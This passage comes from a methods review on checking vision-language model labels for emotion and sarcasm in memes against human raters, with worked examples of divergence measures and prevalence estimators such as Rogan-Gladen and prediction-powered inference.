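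Comparing a model's labels for a meme and a slightly edited version can show why the model fails. Sharma and Patil's dataset, MemeCF, lists the detail that decides the label for each of its 9,895 memes and a small change that should reverse it. One meme has the caption "we will drink 'responsibly'" and a film villain making air quotes with his fingers. Removing the quotation marks and the gesture makes the statement sincere. Sharma and Patil's published scores are for the original memes, so a researcher using this test has to make the edited versions and run the model on them.

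A good set also includes edits that should not change the emotion, such as adding a hashtag. A model passes a pair only if both labels are right, so a model that gives every meme the same label cannot pass a pair whose emotion should change. People need to label the edited memes too, because edits do not always have the intended effect. In PragMatch, for 10% of the added hashtags and similar edits, most checkers thought the correct answer had changed.

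Another check is to run the model on the picture alone, the text alone and both together. For a meme with printed words, this means erasing the words to get the picture alone and transcribing them to get the text alone. If the labels for the full meme nearly always match those for the text alone, the picture is contributing little. On PragMatch, Qwen3-VL-32B got both captions right for 73.9% of images, but for only 53.8% when it saw no picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored higher without the picture (55.3%) than with it (13.4%), but this did not recur when the researchers rebuilt the test from other MMSD2.0 posts.

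Relying on text can be appropriate. In the sarcasm part of MemeCF, the deciding detail is in the text for 65% of the items, in the image for 31% and in both for 4%. It therefore helps to have a few raters label the text alone as well, because if they understand the joke without the picture, the model may also have based its label on the text alone.

### Asking for the intended meaning first

An obvious remedy is to make the model work out what the maker meant before it answers. Mukhametsharip and colleagues tried this with a five-step prompt. The model described the image, described the text, explained what they meant together, stated the author's intended message and then said whether the caption was sarcastic. The table gives the percentage of images for which each model judged both the sarcastic and the mismatched caption correctly:

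| | Direct question | Intended message first |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.4 | 25.8 |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.2 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.4 | 38.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 50.6 | 28.1 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 52.2 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.9 | 11.9 |

The prompt improved results for the three models that had missed most of the sarcasm and worsened them for the three that had done better. With the prompt, Qwen3-VL-32B detected 90% of the sarcastic captions instead of 87%, but it also labelled as sarcastic 86% of the mismatched captions, which came from unrelated pictures. This is probably because the prompt implies that there is a message to find, so the model produces one even when the caption has none.

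Real collections contain few random captions, so the fall to 11.9% exaggerates the harm. The literal captions are a better guide to what might happen with sincere memes. The longer prompt still substantially increased the share of literal captions that Qwen3-VL-32B called sarcastic, from 17% with the direct question to 27%.

Other studies of step-by-step prompts report mixed or modest results. In tests by Gavit and colleagues, asking for reasoning without examples raised the sentiment score of all four models but lowered the sarcasm score of three. Zhao and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score for stating the poster's intent from 16.0 to 19.1. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic, reporting that prompts about people's mental states significantly improve strong closed models across a benchmark of 24 emotion tasks. Its prompts for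 the hardest tasks, which include sarcasm, ask about the gap between literal and intended meaning. Even with better results across the benchmark, these prompts could cause more false alarms on sincere memes.

The researcher might use a less leading prompt that has the model first judge whether the maker means the caption literally, with "cannot tell" as an option, and then label the emotion. They should compare any new prompt with the direct question on pilot memes and check ironic and sincere memes separately. If a prompt corrects the labels of 20 angry memes but causes 30 sincere ones to be mislabelled as angry, it makes the labels less accurate overall.

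Telling the model to answer as a member of the relevant culture helps less. When Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to respond as an American, its sentiment accuracy on American memes rose only from 54.2% to 55.0%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B improved from 40.4% to 46.2% when told to respond as an American, but it reached 47.0% when told to respond as a Chinese person, so cultural knowledge is unlikely to explain the gain.

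Further training can improve accuracy much more. Wu reports that LLaVA-v1.5-7B's accuracy on MMSD2.0 rose from 48% to 85% after training on examples from that dataset. Zhao and colleagues raised Qwen3-VL-8B's from 75% to 84% with a method that penalises answers for repeating the literal description. These gains may not carry over to other datasets, because a model can learn the habits of one dataset's writers and annotators. Training can also lower accuracy when examples are scarce. After Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 70% of MemeBridge, its accuracy on the test memes fell from 87% to 61% for the four further labels.

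If no prompt works well enough, a model that over-reports sarcasm can still save some human effort. GPT-4V's results on MMSD imply that people could have found nearly 97% of the sarcastic posts by reading only the 65% of all posts that it flagged. They could then label the emotion of those posts and leave the rest to the model. The validation sample should include unflagged posts, because checking them is the only way to find out how much sarcasm the model has missed.

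## Whether model labels reflect the spread of human opinion

The "distribution" of emotions usually means how common each emotion is in a collection, such as the share of memes that express anger. It can also mean how people's reactions to a single item vary. If six of ten raters are amused by a meme and four are angered by it, its distribution is 60% amusement and 40% anger.

If most of ten raters feel amusement at a meme and four feel anger, a majority label records "amusement" and leaves out the anger. Across 100 memes that split raters this way, the majority labels would be 100% amusement, although anger received 40% of the votes. Counting votes instead of majority labels includes all the reactions, not only the most common one for each meme.

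Vote totals across all memes can also hide disagreement between raters. If ten people rate each of 100 memes, the totals are the same whether 50 memes amuse everyone and 50 anger everyone, or every meme splits the raters five to five. A model could match those totals without predicting which memes are divisive, so testing whether it reflects the spread of opinion requires comparing its predictions with the human votes on each meme.

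### Measuring how closely two distributions match

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the human shares p and the model's shares q with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no emotion in common. Suppose that human raters label a meme 60% amusement and 40% anger, while a model gives it 90% amusement and 10% anger. The average distribution is 75% amusement and 25% anger. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from that average is 0.078 for the raters and 0.105 for the model, so the JSD is ½ × 0.078 + ½ × 0.105 = 0.09.

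The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least "work" needed to turn one into the other. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) defines work as the amount moved times the distance it moves. On a rating scale, the distance between 2 and 5 is 3. Emotion categories don't have distances like this, so the researcher has to choose them.

A third option is to correlate the human and model shares across all the emotions on the list. The table compares three possible model outputs for the meme, using Mikels' eight emotions. It omits the five emotions that got no human votes and no share in any of the outputs.

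| | Amusement | Anger | Sadness | JSD | Wasserstein, all emotions 1 apart | Wasserstein, anger and sadness 0.2 apart | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *People* | 60% | 40% | 0% | | | | |
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Model B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Model C | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

Model C, which confuses anger with sadness, has the worst JSD and correlation but the best Wasserstein distance if those two emotions are treated as close. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on predicting annotator disagreement, used Wasserstein distance only for ordered scales. For other labels it used Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between shares. JSD is also a reasonable default for emotion categories, unless the researcher can justify a set of distances between emotions in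 advance.

Human label distributions also vary by chance. Two panels of ten people drawn from a population that splits 60/40 between two labels would differ by an average JSD of about 0.04, so a model's JSD from a human panel needs to be compared with the JSD between human panels.

### Models and voters on MultiEmo-Bench

Chen and colleagues compared the answers of 11 models with the votes of 20 raters per image. Each model gave each of the eight emotions a score from 0 to 100 for whether the image would make people feel it. The emotion with the highest score counted as the model's choice.

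GPT-5 did best, choosing a top-voted emotion on 51.05% of images. GPT-5.1 did so on 48.14%, GPT-4o on 45.90% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 35.10%. These figures probably understate performance on ordinary images, because the benchmark over-represents images with disputed labels and many of its images have no clear top-voted emotion.

Chen and colleagues then compared the scores for all eight emotions with the votes. Lower is better for the first five measures, and higher is better for the rest:

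| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Two halves of the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev distance (largest gap on any emotion) | 0.657 | 0.595 | 0.559 |
| Canberra distance (gaps relative to the size of the values) | 4.859 | 4.920 | 2.647 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.268 | 0.233 | 0.097 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence (a one-sided relative of JSD) | 1.294 | 1.200 | – |
| JSD | 0.322 | 0.328 | – |
| Cosine similarity | 0.813 | 0.811 | 0.821 |
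| Pearson correlation | 0.634 | 0.629 | 0.700 |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 0.615 | 0.588 | 0.656 |

GPT-4o was closer to the human raters than GPT-5.1 on five of the eight measures, although GPT-5.1 identified the top emotion more often. Most of the differences are tiny, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-4o is better at predicting the spread of opinion.

The two models differed on an image of a face with a distorted pattern. Nine raters felt disgust and four felt fear. GPT-4o gave disgust a score of 70, but GPT-5.1 gave it only 20. Chen and colleagues observe that GPT-5.1 often gives low scores to other emotions when it treats one as dominant. GPT-4o's higher scores can overstate a rare response, though, as it also gave amusement 80 when only one rater felt amused.

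The last column of the table compares two random halves of the raters, averaged over ten random splits. GPT-4o's correlation is 0.634 and the human one is 0.700, but GPT-4o was compared with all 20 raters instead of ten, which raises its correlation. By the reliability formula used earlier for arousal ratings, its correlation with ten raters would be about 0.58, which nearly doubles the gap.

The distances are harder to interpret than the correlations. A score of 70 for disgust indicates confidence that the image will disgust people, not a prediction that 70% of them will feel disgust. The paper also gives two different Wasserstein distances for GPT-5 on the same task, 0.240 and 0.145, while its correlations are the same in both places. A researcher who wants vote shares should ask the model for them directly, for example "Out of 20 viewers, how many would feel each emotion?", and test the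 answers against real votes.

### Asking one model to judge several answers

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model could improve its answers by reviewing other models' answers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each saw the answers and reasons from all three models, without knowing which model had written them. Each model had to explain why each answer might be right and why it might be wrong, then give a final score.

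| Judge | Top-voted emotion, before | After | Pearson correlation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.05% | 46.97% | 0.631 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.62% | 41.46% | 0.541 | 0.526 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.10% | 38.27% | 0.519 | 0.503 |

Only the weakest model got better at finding the top emotion, and the correlation with human votes fell for all three models. On a picture of crushed cans overflowing from a recycling bin, 15 of 20 raters felt disgust. GPT-5 first scored disgust at 70, then lowered it to 35 after reviewing the three answers. Gemini raised its score from 20 to 75.

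The design may have contributed to the poor results. Judges saw each earlier score only as "yes" or "no", so a score of 51 looked the same as 95. Showing judges the numbers might work better, but averaging the scores would be simpler and take less compute, so it could be tried first.

### Leading emotions and human uncertainty in text

The most detailed study of this question uses text rather than images. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, which has 28 emotion categories, and 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, which people had rated for valence, arousal and dominance. Four language models each answered 40 times per text, giving 640,000 responses.

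For the Reddit comments, the researchers measured JSD and also entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly between two emotions. If a model's answers vary most on the texts that divide people, human and model entropy should correlate strongly.

| | Average JSD | Correlation of entropies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.20 |
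| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.24 |
| *RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions* | 0.299 | 0.47 |

The four general models gave little indication of which comments would divide people. They came closest to the human distribution when all the raters agreed. They also did better on emotions that people name outright. Across comments, the models' shares for gratitude correlated with human shares at 0.63 to 0.76, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 for approval. The title's claim that models capture labels holds much better for some emotions than for others.

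The JSD figures probably overstate how far the models were from human opinion, because each comment had only three to five raters. If 60% of people would choose one emotion and 40% another, a model that gave exactly those shares would still have an average JSD of 0.09 from the votes of three raters. The small number of raters isn't the whole explanation, because RoBERTa, a small model trained on this dataset, matched the same votes much more closely. However, the test comments seem to come from the full dataset, so RoBERTa may have seen some of them in training.

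A model can also achieve a low distance by keeping its ratings close to the middle of the scale. This is the main reason Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error on EmoBank, 0.41 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4-mini had a larger error (0.51) but tracked the differences between sentences better, with a correlation of 0.67 for valence, compared with 0.49 for Qwen.

Inoshita and colleagues then tried to correct the Reddit distributions using human labels. The most effective method, isotonic regression, learns to convert the model's share for each emotion into a human share, without ever converting a higher model share into a lower human one. They fitted it on four-fifths of the comments and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every fifth had been tested. JSD fell by 12% for GPT and Claude and by 14% for Llama, but rose from 0.453 to 0.471 for Qwen. Even the best corrected score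 was much worse than RoBERTa's.

Results for images could well be worse. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 225 pairs in which five people judged whether a statement followed from a caption, contradicted it or did neither, and later judged the same statement against the photograph. People disagreed about equally often in both versions, but the 13 VLMs matched the distribution of human answers less well for photographs than for captions. The models' uncertainty was again only weakly related to human uncertainty. The study did not test emotion labels, but both tasks require a model to interpret a scene that people may read differently.

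### Sampling one model many times

Running the same model repeatedly produces a spread of answers, but for different reasons than people disagree. People differ in their experiences and tastes, and they can be quite sure of opposite answers. When the raters in the study by Riedler and colleagues split three to two, their confidence still averaged about 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when they all agreed.

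In Inoshita and colleagues' data, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 brought every model closer to the human distributions, with Llama's Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) falling from 0.636 to 0.568. But the correlation between human and model entropy did not exceed 0.22 at any single temperature. Higher temperatures made the models' answers more varied overall, but the variation was not concentrated where people disagreed.

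*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a similar result for ratings of AI-written answers: the spread of model ratings correlated weakly or not at all with the spread of human ratings. Extra reasoning may not help either. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested 60 set-ups on three text tasks. Models trained to reason towards answers that a computer can check became worse at predicting disagreement, although asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions.

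Nowicki and colleagues used the spread of each model's 50 ratings per image as a rough proxy for variation among raters. They left the comparison with the human standard deviations to future work, so 50 ratings from one model can't yet replace ratings from 50 people.

### Combining several models

Disagreement between different models is more useful, at least for finding contested items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used 13 language models to repeat yes-or-no text classifications from 14 political science studies, and also labelled the texts themselves. The models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the three researchers.

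*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that predictions varied much more between models from different providers than between models from the same provider. With three models from different providers, accuracy on 825 expert-labelled utterances fell as the models disagreed more.

The models' votes do not necessarily match human proportions. If ten models all take a sarcastic caption literally, they will all label the meme as happiness, even if people split evenly between amusement and anger. Researchers can use model disagreement to choose extra images for a large panel of raters, but to estimate the spread of opinion they still need a random sample that includes images on which the models agree.

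### Describing the rater in the prompt

Another approach is to tell the model whose reaction to predict. Nowicki and colleagues tested this on the AI-generated LAI-GAI images. They described each rater to Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash in one of three ways: by age, gender and country; by mood; or by all four. Mood was how strongly the rater had reported feeling the emotion in question before seeing the image.

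The effects were small and inconsistent. Age, gender and country alone generally made predictions slightly worse. The full description reduced Gemma's error for arousal by 0.34 standard deviations. It reduced Gemini's error by 0.12 standard deviations for arousal and about 0.10 for amusement and joy, but did not help Gemini with excitement or nurturant love. For excitement, fear and neutral, some descriptions helped one model and hurt the other.

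The gain on arousal is plausible, because somebody who already feels agitated will probably report some agitation after seeing a picture. But a researcher would have to ask each person about their mood first, and could then ask for their reaction to the image too. Nowicki and colleagues call the test an exploratory pilot.

Results on text are no more encouraging. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, calls such simulations "methodologically limited". *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* reports little variation when LLMs imitated individual experts using the experts' own writing. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to rate offensiveness as a member of a given demographic group. In 20 trials, the 90% confidence interval from its ratings for people aged 35–49 never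 contained that group's true average.

### Sampling people to estimate group views

Mehrotra and colleagues propose using the model's answers but spending more of the human budget on groups that the model predicts poorly. Their method, perspective-driven inference, works as follows:

1. Get a model rating for every item, and collect some human ratings at random.
2. Train a simple program to predict the model's squared error from the rater's age, gender and other characteristics.
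3. Collect the next batch of human ratings, with a higher chance of selection where the predicted error is larger, and update the program after each batch.
4. For each group, add to the model's average the average human-minus-model difference, weighting each human rating by 1 divided by its chance of selection.

The weights correct for over-sampling, like those in the earlier disgust example. A researcher studying emotions could code each answer as 1 for anger and 0 for anything else. A group's average would then be the proportion of its answers that are anger.

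Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on politeness and offensiveness ratings of text, with 200 human ratings per trial. The table shows the average error in the estimated group means when the method corrected GPT-5.2:

| | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 and over, random sampling | 13.6% | 5.6% |
| Aged 50 and over, adaptive sampling | 11.2% | 5.2% |
| Average of three age groups, random sampling | 6.4% | 3.9% |
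| Average of three age groups, adaptive sampling | 7.1% | 6.0% |

Both sampling methods did far better on offensiveness than GPT-5.2 alone, whose error for the oldest group was at least 24%. Adaptive sampling helped that group slightly but made the average across age groups worse. The researchers present adaptive sampling as a way to help groups that models predict poorly, not as a general improvement.

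The gain for the oldest group came from very few people's answers. On politeness, adaptive sampling raised that group's number of ratings from about 9 to 12 per trial. A researcher who already knows which groups matter could instead set a quota for each, for example 100 ratings from people over 50, and weight the results in the same way. Adaptive sampling makes more sense when the researcher doesn't know where the model fails and can collect enough ratings to find out. In simulations with 10,000 items, it beat random sampling only when people rated at least 20% of the items.

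Either approach estimates a group's average over a whole collection. Two groups could both react with anger 30% of the time but to different memes. Finding out how a group divides over a particular meme would still require a panel of its members.

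## Estimating how common each emotion is

In *Meme Similarity and Emotion Detection using Multimodal Analysis*, Konyspay, Shamoi and colleagues (2025) sorted 6,992 memes from the Memotion dataset into six emotions. They reported 44.65% joy, 33.98% anger, about 9% each for fear and sadness, 2% surprise and 1% love.

The study assigned emotions with DistilBERT, a small text classifier that read only the words in each meme, rather than with a VLM. The researchers had trained it on 20,000 Twitter messages and report an accuracy of 93%, presumably on tweets. In their only test with people, 51 participants judged whether groups of memes looked similar, and on average 67% of them agreed with the grouping. A different model had produced the groups, and the test did not check the emotion labels.

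Before accepting the shares, a reader would need to know how often the classifier labels angry memes as angry and how often it labels other memes as angry. Measuring this requires human labels for a random sample of these memes. The paper refers both to emotions that memes evoke and to emotions in their text, so it is also unclear whose emotion the labels describe. Some memes had no text for the classifier to read. The list of six emotions had no option for amusement or for no emotion, so every labelled meme counted towards one of the six.

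### Why raw counts are biased

A model's count of angry memes consists of the angry memes it finds and the other memes it wrongly includes. Therefore

measured share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share),

or q = rθ + f(1 − θ), where θ is the true share, r the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. "True" here means according to human raters.

In the earlier sample of 400 memes, the model found 40 of the 80 angry memes and mislabeled 8 of the other 320 as angry, so r is 0.5 and f is 0.025. The formula gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.025 × 80% = 12%, which is the share of memes it labeled angry.

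The two kinds of error cancel only if the model misses exactly as many memes as it wrongly includes. This happens when θ = f / (f + 1 − r), which is 4.8% for this model. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out, a raw count is too high when the true share is below this point and too low when it is above:

| True share of anger | Share the model reports |
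|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 12.0% |
| 50% | 26.3% |

If the model labels 12.5% of 10,000 memes as angry, the usual 95% interval is 12.5% ± 0.6 percentage points. This narrow interval describes how often the model applies the label "anger", not how often people would.

By the same formula, the 34% for anger in the study by Konyspay and colleagues is consistent with very different true shares. If their classifier correctly labeled 80% of angry memes and wrongly labeled 20% of the others as angry, the true share would be about 23%. If those rates were 60% and 5%, the true share would be about 53%. Neither pair of error rates is implausible for a classifier that was trained on tweets and cannot process the picture.

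For rare emotions, false positives matter far more than misses, because nearly all the images don't evoke the emotion and could be wrongly included. The earlier model, which found 90% of the images evoking an emotion and wrongly included 5% of the rest, would give an estimate of 6.7% when the true share is 2%. Finding every image that evokes the emotion would make the estimate slightly worse, at 6.9%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 1% would lower it to 2.8%.

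*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a model that reads text and images to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a model that finds 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else will flag 0.19% in total, nearly double the true share. The team therefore writes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, as long as the model still finds enough of the violations.

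### People alone

The simplest unbiased estimate uses only human labels. People label a random sample of m memes, and the estimate is h, the share they call angry. Its variance is h(1 − h)/m. For the 400 memes, the standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 0.02, so the estimate is 20.0% ± 3.9 points.

Estimating how common each emotion is from human labels alone requires only a random sample and labels that measure the right thing. Any method that adds model labels should be compared with this estimate, because a correction that gives a wider interval than the human sample alone is not worth using.

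### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the model's error rates are known, a researcher can solve the bias formula for the true share:

θ = (q − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose that the 400 memes are a random sample from a large collection, and that the model labels 10,000 further memes drawn at random from the same collection. It calls 12.5% of them angry. Then

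θ = (0.125 − 0.025) / (0.5 − 0.025) = 0.100 / 0.475 = 21.1%.

The error rates are themselves estimates, so the interval has to include their uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²,

where n is the number of further memes, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of angry and other memes in the human-labelled sample. Here the three terms in the square brackets are 0.000011, 0.000047 and 0.000139. Dividing their sum by 0.475² gives a variance of 0.00087 and an interval of ± 5.8 points.

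That interval is wider than the one from the human sample alone. About 70% of the variance comes from the sensitivity estimate, because it is based on only 80 angry memes. The 10,000 model labels account for about 6%, so adding more would hardly narrow the interval. Dividing by r − f magnifies all the uncertainty. When r − f is close to zero, the model labels angry memes as angry about as often as it does other memes, and the corrected share can take almost any value.

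The correction can also fail completely for a rare emotion. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check that flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and points out that no correction of this kind can recover a true share from a measured share of zero. Emotion labels can have the same problem. On IAPS, Gemini 3 Flash used the label "anger" five times and was wrong each time, so its sensitivity to anger was zero and the formula would give a meaningless result.

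Correcting a measured share for the model's errors gives a negative number when the share is below the false positive rate, and researchers usually replace that number with zero. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the model's false positive rate is 3.2%, but this comes from three errors in 94 cases, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 9%. A corrected share of zero is therefore weak evidence that a category is absent.

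### Correcting all the emotions at once

Applying the formula to each emotion separately can give shares that do not add up to 100%. It also assumes that the model is equally likely to say "anger" for every kind of meme that is not angry. The version for several categories avoids both problems by using the full table of model labels against human labels. Lee and colleagues write it as

θ = M⁻¹q,

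where q is the list of measured shares and M contains the proportion of memes with each human label that receive each model label. Inverting M is the same as solving one equation per emotion. In the example, suppose that the model labels the 10,000 further memes as 50% happiness, 12.5% anger and 37.5% other. With H, A and O as the true shares, the equations are

0.900H + 0.400A + 0.150O = 0.500

0.025H + 0.500A + 0.025O = 0.125

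0.075H + 0.100A + 0.825O = 0.375.

In the first equation, the happiness labels come from 90% of happy memes, 40% of angry ones and 15% of the rest. Solving the equations gives 39.6% happiness, 21.1% anger and 39.3% other. The correction lowers the estimated share of happy memes by about 10 percentage points, mostly because the model often labels angry memes as happy.

With eight emotions there are 56 error rates to estimate, and a rare emotion may have only a few human-labelled examples. Lee and colleagues simulated the correction with six categories, 1,000 items and 200 human labels. For one category with a true count of 250, the raw count averaged 312 and the corrected count 265. But judging by their published standard errors, the corrected count typically varied by about 37 between runs, and the raw count by only about 8. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rarely used categories before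 correcting.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and false positive rate. It measures how far the model's share is from the human share in the human-labelled sample, and adds this difference to the model's share in the further memes:

θ = q + (h − qₛ),

where qₛ is the model's share in the human-labelled sample. In the example, people call 20% of the 400 memes angry and the model calls 12% angry, so the difference is 8 points and the estimate is 12.5% + 8% = 20.5%.

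Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, set out the calculation step by step for social scientists. The variance is

q(1 − q)/n + s²/m,

where s² is the variance of the human-minus-model difference across the sample. That difference is 1 for the 40 angry memes the model missed, −1 for the 8 it wrongly included and 0 for the other 352. Its average is 0.08, so s² = 48/400 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The variance is 0.000011 + 0.000284 = 0.000295, and the interval is ± 3.4 points.

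The estimates for all the emotions add up to 100%. They are unbiased no matter how inaccurate the model is, as long as the human-labelled memes are a random sample of the same collection. For example, if the model never assigns the label "anger", q and qₛ are both zero and the estimate for anger equals the human share.

A poor model can still make the interval wider than the human sample alone would. The tuned version, often called PPI++, prevents this in large samples by using only part of the model's information:

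θ = h + λ(q − qₛ).

With λ = 0 this is the human sample alone, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. The value that minimises the variance is

λ = [n / (n + m)] × covariance of human and model labels / variance of model labels.

In the example, the covariance is 40/400 − 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.076 and the variance of the model labels is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056, so λ is 0.69. The estimate is 20% + 0.69 × 0.5% = 20.3%, with an interval of ± 3.2 points.

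| Method | Estimated share of anger | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model count | 12.5% | ± 0.6 |
| People alone | 20.0% | ± 3.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 21.1% | ± 5.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 20.5% | ± 3.4 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 20.3% | ± 3.2 |

### Why 10,000 model labels add so little

The value of the model labels depends mainly on how well they track the human ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), a study of machine translation, shows that when automatic scores are plentiful, the proportion of human labels they save is roughly the square of their correlation with human scores. For anger in the meme example, the correlation is 0.58, which squares to 0.34, so the model saves about a third of the human work. Its 10,000 labels are worth about 200 extra human ones.

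Labelling a million more memes with the same model would leave the interval at about ± 3.2 points. A better model would help much more, since a correlation of 0.9 with the human labels would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 80%. If the goal is to estimate one emotion's share, a researcher with a mediocre model might do better to pay for a few hundred more human labels than to set up a large labelling run. The model labels are still useful if the study needs a label for every item.

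A real dataset shows a similar pattern. In *AraCrypto-ML*, Bessghaier, Rouine and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 10,000 Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency by purpose, such as teaching, promoting or warning. People then labelled a random 1,000 of them. The model labelled 23.9% of all posts promotional. In the random sample, it found 126 of the 141 promotional posts but also wrongly labelled 106 others promotional.

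The Rogan-Gladen correction lowered the share to 15.0%, with an interval of 12.2% to 17.6%. Other estimates can be calculated from the published counts. The human sample alone gives 14.1% ± 2.2 points, which is more precise than the corrected figure. Ordinary prediction-powered inference gives 14.9% ± 2.3 points, and the tuned version gives 14.5% ± 1.7 points. All four estimates are far below the raw count, so checking the labels mattered much more than the choice of method. Only the tuned version is more precise than the human sample alone, so it is the only method that made the 9,000 extra posts worth labelling for this purpose.

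### Which estimator to use

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the estimators for large random samples in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that ordinary prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the model is perfect, and that for a yes-or-no category, no standard estimator using the same labels is more precise than the tuned version.

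In the simulations, people labelled between 1% and 10% of 2,000 items. The tuned version's intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than the ordinary version's. When sensitivity was 0.6 and the false positive rate was 0.4, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI answers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted the votes in three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons, and the researchers used a random 10% of the human votes to correct the predictions. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

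| Method | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 27–30 |
| Ordinary prediction-powered inference | 35–44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 |

Intervals from the raw predictions were narrow, but in several cases they never contained the true value. The comparison did not include an estimate from the human votes alone, but the ordinary formula would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide for those 41 to 49 votes. Even the best method therefore gained nothing from the models' predictions, which were too inaccurate on this task (r − f was between 0.14 and 0.46).

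Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a model must be for the Rogan-Gladen estimator to beat human labels alone, given unlimited model labels. If the model is equally accurate on members and non-members of a category, it must be right about 85% of the time when the category's true share is 50%. By the same formula, the required accuracy is about 89% for a share of 20% and 96% for a share of 5%. None of the seven models they tested met this threshold on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

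Even so, Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it can remain accurate when the true share changes. Suppose a researcher applies the results from the 400 memes, of which 20% are angry, to a new collection in which only 5% are. If the model's error rates are the same, it will label 4.9% of the new collection angry. Rogan-Gladen corrects this to 5%, but prediction-powered inference adds the old difference of 8 points and gives 12.9%.

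The disagreement is mostly about where the human labels come from. If people label a random sample of the collection under study, tuned prediction-powered inference is the better choice. Rogan-Gladen has an advantage only when the human labels come from a different collection, and then its result depends on error rates that nobody has checked in the collection under study.

### Using the model's probabilities

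Prediction-powered inference works with any number the model produces, so a researcher can replace each yes-or-no anger label with a probability of anger. Halterman and Keith note that probabilities often improve estimates of how common a category is, but that getting well-calibrated probabilities from a generative model is still an open problem. According to *CLSGen* (2026), token probabilities depend on how the model splits text into tokens, and the confidence levels that models write in their answers tend to be too high.

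Adding up poorly calibrated probabilities can give a wrong estimate of how common an emotion is, as the earlier results on images that evoke emotions showed. Poor calibration does not bias prediction-powered inference, because the sample labeled by people corrects the average. The probabilities only need to separate memes that are more likely to be angry from those that are less likely.

Suppose that the 352 memes that the model did not call angry include 80 with a fairly high probability of anger. People call 32 of these 80 angry, but only 8 of the remaining 272. The researcher can then use three groups instead of two:

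| Group | Memes in the sample | Angry according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Model says "anger" | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Borderline | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Model says something else | 272 | 8 (3%) |

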